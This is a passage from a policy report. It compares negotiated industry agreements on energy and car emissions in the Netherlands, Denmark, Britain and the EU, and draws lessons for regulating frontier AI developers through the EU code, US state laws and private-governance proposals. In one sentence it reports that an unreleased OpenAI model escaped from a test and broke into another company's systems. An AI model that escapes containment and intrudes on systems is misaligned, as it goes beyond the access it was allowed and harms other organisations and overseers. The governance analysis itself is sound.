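The government made more than 70 covenants with industry after 1989, according to *Conditions for the success of negotiated agreements*, by researchers who evaluated the covenants for the environment ministry. A related study, *Voluntary agreements as a way to stimulate industrial environment*, judged the results generally positive and found that compliance was no lower when targets were ambitious. The compliance finding suggests that governments could ask more of AI developers, although firms may have accepted ambitious targets only where they already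 knew how to meet them.

A later covenant, which began in 2001, failed. The largest energy users promised to be among the most efficient in the world by 2012, and the government promised them no further national rules or taxes on energy and carbon dioxide. But the government could not bind the European Union, whose emissions trading scheme began in 2005 and covered many of the same plants. The government abandoned the covenant in 2008, partly because it conflicted with the trading scheme and partly because its results were disappointing.

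### Danish agreements and the carbon tax

Denmark has taxed industry's carbon dioxide emissions since 1993. From 1996, a company with high energy costs could pay a lower rate by signing a three-year agreement with the national energy agency. For the most energy-intensive processes, the rate under an agreement stayed at €0.40 a tonne, while the ordinary rate rose from €0.70 in 1996 to €3.40 in 2000. A factory emitting 20,000 tonnes a year would have saved €6,000 by signing in the first year and €60,000 a year by 2000. Energy audits and the checks that followed cost a firm between €17,000 and €56,000, though it could claim a subsidy for half the audit.

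Firms usually accept an energy investment only if it pays for itself within one or two years. The agreements required investments that would take about four years to pay back, which firms would not otherwise have made. A firm that broke its agreement owed the full tax, backdated.

Thomas Bjørner and Henrik Jensen compared 60 companies that had agreements with about 3,700 that did not. According to *Effectiveness energy covenants* (Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues, 2010), they found that companies with agreements cut their energy use by 9 per cent between 1993 and 1997, or by 6 per cent after allowing for the effect of the lower tax. Bjørner and Jensen attributed the cut to the clear threat of a higher tax. The rebate was still less than €1 a tonne in 1997, so firms may have been responding to the higher rates they knew were coming.

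In a separate survey of 150 firms, researchers estimated that agreements caused about two thirds of the energy savings. Many of the audits only recorded what firms already knew, so the agreements seem to have worked more by making managers act on known ways to save energy than by finding new ones.

The Danish government expected the tax itself to cut emissions more than the agreements would. IEA's *Green Tax Package 1995* gives the government's estimate that the whole package would cut emissions by 2.3 million tonnes a year by 2005. Officials attributed half of that cut to the taxes, about 0.4 million tonnes to the agreements, and the rest to subsidies.

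### British agreements and the energy levy

In April 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax that added about 15 per cent to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could get an 80 per cent discount by joining a Climate Change Agreement. Each industry's association negotiated an overall target for 2010 with the government, and individual sites then took on their own targets. Plants that missed their targets were supposed to lose the discount at the next two-yearly check.

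Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014) argue in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* that the targets were too easy. On average, they required energy efficiency to improve by 11 per cent in ten years. The government expected an improvement of only 4.8 per cent without them, but other forecasts put the figure at 9.5 or even 11.5 per cent. By 2002 the industries had reported saving 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, already more than their 2010 target of 2.5 million. A collapse in steel production explains much of this, but other industries also far exceeded their targets.

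Industries could choose the year from which to measure their progress, and more than two thirds chose one before 2000, so they could count savings made before the agreements existed. Officials could also relax a target later if output fell or a firm's products changed. If an industry met its overall target, all its sites kept the discount, including about 250 that had missed their own targets in 2004.

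#### Comparing the agreements with the full tax

Firms chose whether to join an agreement or pay the full levy, so Martin and colleagues could not simply compare the two groups of plants. They relied instead on a rule that a plant could join only if an older pollution law covered its processes. A factory that made glass containers qualified, while one that recycled them did not, though both used a lot of energy. Eligibility therefore affected how likely a plant was to pay the full levy but had little to do with its plans for using energy. Before 2001, eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends.

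The table shows how plants paying the full levy changed compared with plants in agreements. The ranges were calculated for this report from the paper's standard errors, and all percentages are approximate.

| Outcome | Estimated difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 23% lower | 1% to 44% lower |
| Energy costs as a share of output | 18% lower | 4% to 32% lower |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 8% lower | 27% lower to 10% higher |
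| Employment | 8% higher | 2% lower to 19% higher |

Without the correction for firms' choices, the difference in electricity use is only about 3 per cent. The corrected estimates are imprecise, but the agreements very probably saved less electricity than the full tax would have. They also cost the government about £366 million a year in lost revenue. The government had offered the discount to protect jobs in heavy industry, but Martin and colleagues found no sign that the full tax destroyed jobs or closed plants. They concluded that charging every business the full rate would have cut energy use substantially further without harming economic performance.

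Both groups in the study faced some policy, so the study can't show whether the agreements were better than no policy. Some economists think they were, because setting a target made managers look at their energy use for the first time. If Parliament would never have passed the full levy on heavy industry, an agreement with a small tax may have been the best deal available. But with the tax already in place, officials could have asked for much more in return for the discount.

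### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean makers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission said it would propose a law if the industry failed.

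The carmakers met an interim target for 2003, when their average was about 163 grams. They had cut 23 grams in eight years and had five years left to cut another 23. Progress then slowed, as buyers chose larger and more powerful cars. In 2008 the average new car in the EU emitted about 154 grams.

The promise applied to the association's average, and no company had its own target. A company that spent heavily on efficient engines would have shared the credit with one that kept selling heavy cars. Dawson and Segerson describe this kind of free riding, but in this case no company made up for the free riders.

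The Commission announced in 2007 that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted one in 2009. The law set an average of 130 grams by 2015 and gave each manufacturer its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The fine was small for the first three grams over the limit and then €95 for each further gram, multiplied by the number of cars sold. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by five grams would have owed €235 million. The industry reached the 130-gram average two years early and was at about 120 by 2015.

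The official figures exaggerate the improvement because they come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40 per cent more in 2015. Official emissions fell by almost a third between those years, but on these figures emissions on the road fell by only about a tenth. The law gave each company a reason to meet its target, but it also strengthened the incentive to do well in the test.

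### The conditions for a durable agreement

Six conditions come up repeatedly in discussions of why agreements hold. None of the four cases met all of them.

| Condition | Dutch energy covenants | Danish agreements | British agreements | Carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable fallback | Yes: permit rules | Yes: the full tax | Yes: the full tax | Only a possible law |
| Measurable target | Yes | No: required investments | Yes, but adjustable | Yes |
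| Independent monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Few parties | No | No | No | Yes |
| Individual liability | For planning and reporting | Yes | Only if the industry also failed | No |
| Regulator able to walk away | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reluctant | Only by passing a law |
| Result | About a third of savings due to the covenants | 6% net cut in energy use | Smaller savings than under the full tax | Target missed |

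Britain is the clearest evidence that a believable fallback is not enough. The levy was already in force, and plants outside an agreement paid five times as much as those inside one. But most plants could meet their targets without trying, so the threat of losing the discount changed little. Danish officials used a similar tax to get firms to make investments they would otherwise have turned down.

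The carmakers' case is also evidence that measurable targets and independent monitoring aren't enough. The industry fell behind even though everyone could see from official sales data that it was doing so. Numerical targets aren't always necessary, either. Denmark's agreements listed actions that a firm had to take, and an outside auditor could check whether it had taken them. This approach may suit frontier AI, because nobody can yet measure risk well, but an inspector can see whether a developer has isolated its test systems from the internet.

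Having few parties seems to matter least. The carmakers' association had only about a dozen members, while the Dutch covenants covered more than a thousand sites and most of the Danish agreements were with greenhouses. But large numbers are easier to manage when a few firms account for much of the energy use. Nielsen's *Experiences with the Danish CO2-tax scheme for industry and the commercial sector* reports that about 15 companies used 40 per cent of Danish industry's energy. There are also few frontier AI developers, but that alone is no reason to expect their agreements to hold.

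Holding each company liable for its own performance is better supported. A Danish firm lost its own rebate if it broke its agreement, whereas a carmaker lost nothing and a British plant could avoid a penalty if its industry as a whole met its target. The Dutch covenants are a partial exception, since a company could miss its target without penalty but was punished if it refused to plan or report. That may be enough where the main problem is that managers have never looked for savings.

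A regulator needs to be able to cancel an agreement easily, though it may not need to do so often. The Danish agency cancelled only a few. Firms may have complied, or officials may not have checked carefully, and the data firms sent in were too poor to show which. When the agency cancelled an agreement, the firm paid more tax and no new law was needed. The Commission could punish the carmakers only by getting a law through the European Parliament and the member states, and that law passed eleven years after the carmakers made their promise.

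Officials may also not want to end an agreement. Hansen (2005), in *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements*, models a government that signs an agreement to shift responsibility, and therefore blame, to an industry association. Such an agreement achieves less than the rule it replaces and is less cost-effective. Hansen compared the model with a set of case studies and thought this motive was often present, but did not consider the evidence conclusive. A government that signed for this reason has little to gain by announcing that the agreement has failed.

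#### Evidence from other countries

The largest comparison is less favourable to agreements than the Danish and Dutch evaluations. Dijkgraaf and colleagues examined 78 energy agreements in 24 rich countries between 1978 and 2006, controlling for taxes, subsidies and standards. They found very little evidence that agreements reduced energy use or emissions, even those with clear goals and explicit sanctions. They found a much clearer effect from energy taxes.

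However, their method could easily miss a modest success. Danish officials estimated that the agreements cut the country's emissions by about 0.6 per cent over a decade. An effect that small would be hard to detect in national statistics, which change by more than that in a cold winter. Their study is therefore good evidence that agreements have not transformed any country's energy use, but it does little to show that none has worked.

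The cases suggest that an agreement works best when a law is already in force, the terms require more than firms had planned, and each firm loses something if it individually fails to meet them. Such schemes can last. The Danish one dates back to 1992 and underwent major changes in 1996, 1999 and 2010, most of which followed changes in the tax system or the findings of an evaluation (Ellegaard Vejen and Maagøe Petersen, 2017).

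### The EU code as a route to compliance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the Danish agreements than to the carmakers' promise, because the AI Act applies whether or not a developer signs. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the code explains how to carry them out.

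A company that signs the code's safety chapter must have a safety framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control of a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept. Before it puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and it normally has to bring in outside evaluators. If a model is involved in a serious incident, the company must send a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a cybersecurity breach.

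Signatories can rely on the code as evidence of compliance until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. A developer that does not sign avoids the code's paperwork but must still show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. This limits what it can gain by free riding, but it also makes the reward for signing small.

The code lets the developer set the most important number, its own acceptable level of risk. The AI Office can object to that level, so the developer has less freedom than it did under the Seoul commitments. But the Office would have to argue that a specific model was too dangerous, and it has far fewer staff than the developer.

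#### Enforcement since August 2026

Under its new powers, the Commission can demand documents, then evaluate the model, then require the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of sales, which is €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

Companies can still negotiate within this process. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission can open a formal dialogue, in which the company may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. The resulting agreement has most of what the White House accord lacks: a written obligation, a regulator to check it, and a fine for breaking it.

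So far officials have used only the early stages of enforcement, by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and no fine has become public. A few months is too short to judge a new regulator. The Act may not cover all of the summer's incidents, because most of its duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market, and several of the models involved were unreleased. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before August 2025.

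The European arrangement meets several of the conditions above. The law is in force, each company is liable for its own conduct, and the Commission can act against one developer without punishing the others. Its weakest point is monitoring, because 36 people can't closely check every frontier model. Denmark's energy agency at first needed up to 31 staff to run its scheme, but by 2006 it needed only three because accredited outside firms had taken over the checks. Relying on outside firms would be harder for AI, because few such firms exist and the methods are still new.

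### State laws that make frameworks binding

Three American states have taken a more direct approach by requiring developers to publish the safety frameworks they were already publishing voluntarily.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies most heavily to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees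 who report dangers. Such protection might have revealed the ignored warnings at OpenAI sooner.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers companies of the same size. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

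The fines are small. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a month's delay would cost a developer $1 billion in sales, as in an earlier example, a $1 million fine equals the sales lost in about 43 minutes of delay. A developer that cared only about the fine would break its framework whenever following it meant holding back a product. An official finding that a company had broken the law would probably hurt more, since customers would notice it and plaintiffs could cite it in court.

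These laws largely remove the problem of holdouts, because a large developer can't avoid the duty by declining to sign. They also make it riskier to ignore a published promise. But they let each company decide what to promise, which gives it a reason to be vague. A company that writes "we will pause at this threshold" now risks a penalty if it doesn't pause, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" does not. Developers had already been weakening their promises to pause before most of these laws took effect, so the laws can't be the main cause, but they do give companies another reason not to restore those promises.

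The Illinois audits will help most if the auditor can judge whether a framework is adequate, which auditors under the White House accord are not asked to do. The laws' reach also depends on thresholds, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power than California's threshold. Federal pre-emption could still override all three laws.

### Three proposals

Some writers want to keep the expertise and speed of private rule-making but back it with a statute. Their proposals differ mainly in who writes the rules and whether developers can choose not to take part.

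| Proposal | Who writes the detailed rules | Can a developer stay out? | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with a government agency's approval | No | Fines, or suspension of a model |
| Regulatory markets | Competing private regulators | No, but it chooses its regulator | Fines on developers; loss of a regulator's licence |
| Opt-in private governance | Competing private bodies | Yes | Loss of protection from lawsuits |

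#### Supervised self-regulation

American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals. Thomas (2026) proposes the same arrangement for frontier AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join a body built on the Frontier Model Forum. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and satisfy the body before releasing the model.

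Under the proposal, every developer would follow the same rules, so a careful one would lose nothing to its rivals. A statute could also protect members from antitrust suits when they agree on safety standards. Members' fees would pay for staff at market salaries, and engineers on loan from the developers would help write the rules, so the body would have much more expertise than a government office. Small rule changes could take effect at once, as they do in finance, where the agency then has 60 days to reverse them.

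The industry could still write rules to suit itself. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotations, which kept their profit margins wide, and the industry's own regulator had not stopped them. Thomas acknowledges this scandal and argues that an AI body can include the reforms that followed from the start, including more public members on governing boards. FINRA also has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. If each of 12 developers had a seat on the board, it would take 13 independent directors to outvote them.

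Hadfield and Clark object in general to relying on industry to set technical standards. Many standards involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress, and they think people accountable to the public should make those choices. The supervising agency could overrule the industry body, but only if its staff understood the rules well enough to spot their flaws.

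Thomas thinks the plan is politically realistic because developers would get uniform national rules and safety advocates would get enforceable ones. Congress still had not passed anything like it when the White House accord appeared five months later. A developer that prefers the present situation has no reason to accept the trade unless it expects a worse outcome without it.

#### Regulatory markets

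*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government decide what regulation should achieve and license private companies to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, not on how much safety they deliver, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

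The main example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. As the experts learned more, they would replace this general standard with more specific requirements. A developer could also deal with one regulator licensed by several countries instead of dealing with each government separately.

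This would ease the shortage of skilled staff in government, because investors would have a reason to fund companies that specialise in testing AI. No developer covered by the law could opt out, either. But it depends on the government being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps each developer's risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year, and a lax one lets it rise to 2 per cent. If each oversees four developers for ten years, the strict regulator has a 67 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 45 per cent chance, so the government could learn little from the record alone about which of them deserved its licence.

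The government would therefore have to test the regulators' methods. Thomas objects that it would need to develop and run its own tests, repeating the work it had paid others to do. Competition may also encourage leniency, since a developer can switch to a regulator that finds fewer problems. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of a regulator losing its licence to prevent this, and they suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market so that the government is able to close one down. The risk of leniency seems serious, because the factory auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when their clients no longer chose and paid them. Paying the regulators from a central fund would reduce this risk, but would also remove some of the competition.

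#### Private governance in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license private bodies to set standards for participating developers and audit them each year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

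Ball compares AI developers to electricity companies, which are not liable when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Lawsuits are also a costly way to compensate victims, who receive only about half of what defendants pay. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. The certificate would not protect a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July.

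A developer would join only if the protection were worth more to it than the safeguards cost. Suppose it sees a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit over misuse. It will then spend up to $100 million a year to qualify for the protection. If it thinks courts will rarely hold developers responsible, and puts the chance at 0.2 per cent, it will spend no more than $10 million a year. The possibility of lawsuits has the same role here as the threatened law in Segerson and Miceli's model, and in both cases a weak threat produces weak commitments.

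Writing the protection into a statute would solve part of the government's problem in keeping its promises, because courts would apply it, though a later legislature could still repeal it. The protection would also give developers something of value without a public subsidy, but victims who could no longer sue would bear the cost. Ball suggests that legislators could limit this cost by removing the protection for the largest disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million of damage.

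To stop private bodies from competing to be lenient, Ball would let the commission withdraw a negligent body's licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. Members would then have a reason to avoid a careless body. But the threat is harder to believe because carrying it out would punish careful developers along with the careless one. The threat to impose a law on a whole industry because of one holdout has the same problem. Thomas adds that pressure from other members would be weak in a body with few members, and Ball expects some bodies to serve small niches.

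Thomas's main criticism is that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race. He makes the same criticism of SB 813, a California bill that would give legal benefits to developers that licensed organisations had verified. A developer that stayed out could release its models sooner and accept the risk of lawsuits. For the worst disasters, that risk may not deter it much, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, nine tenths of the loss would fall on other people, whether or not the developer had been verified.
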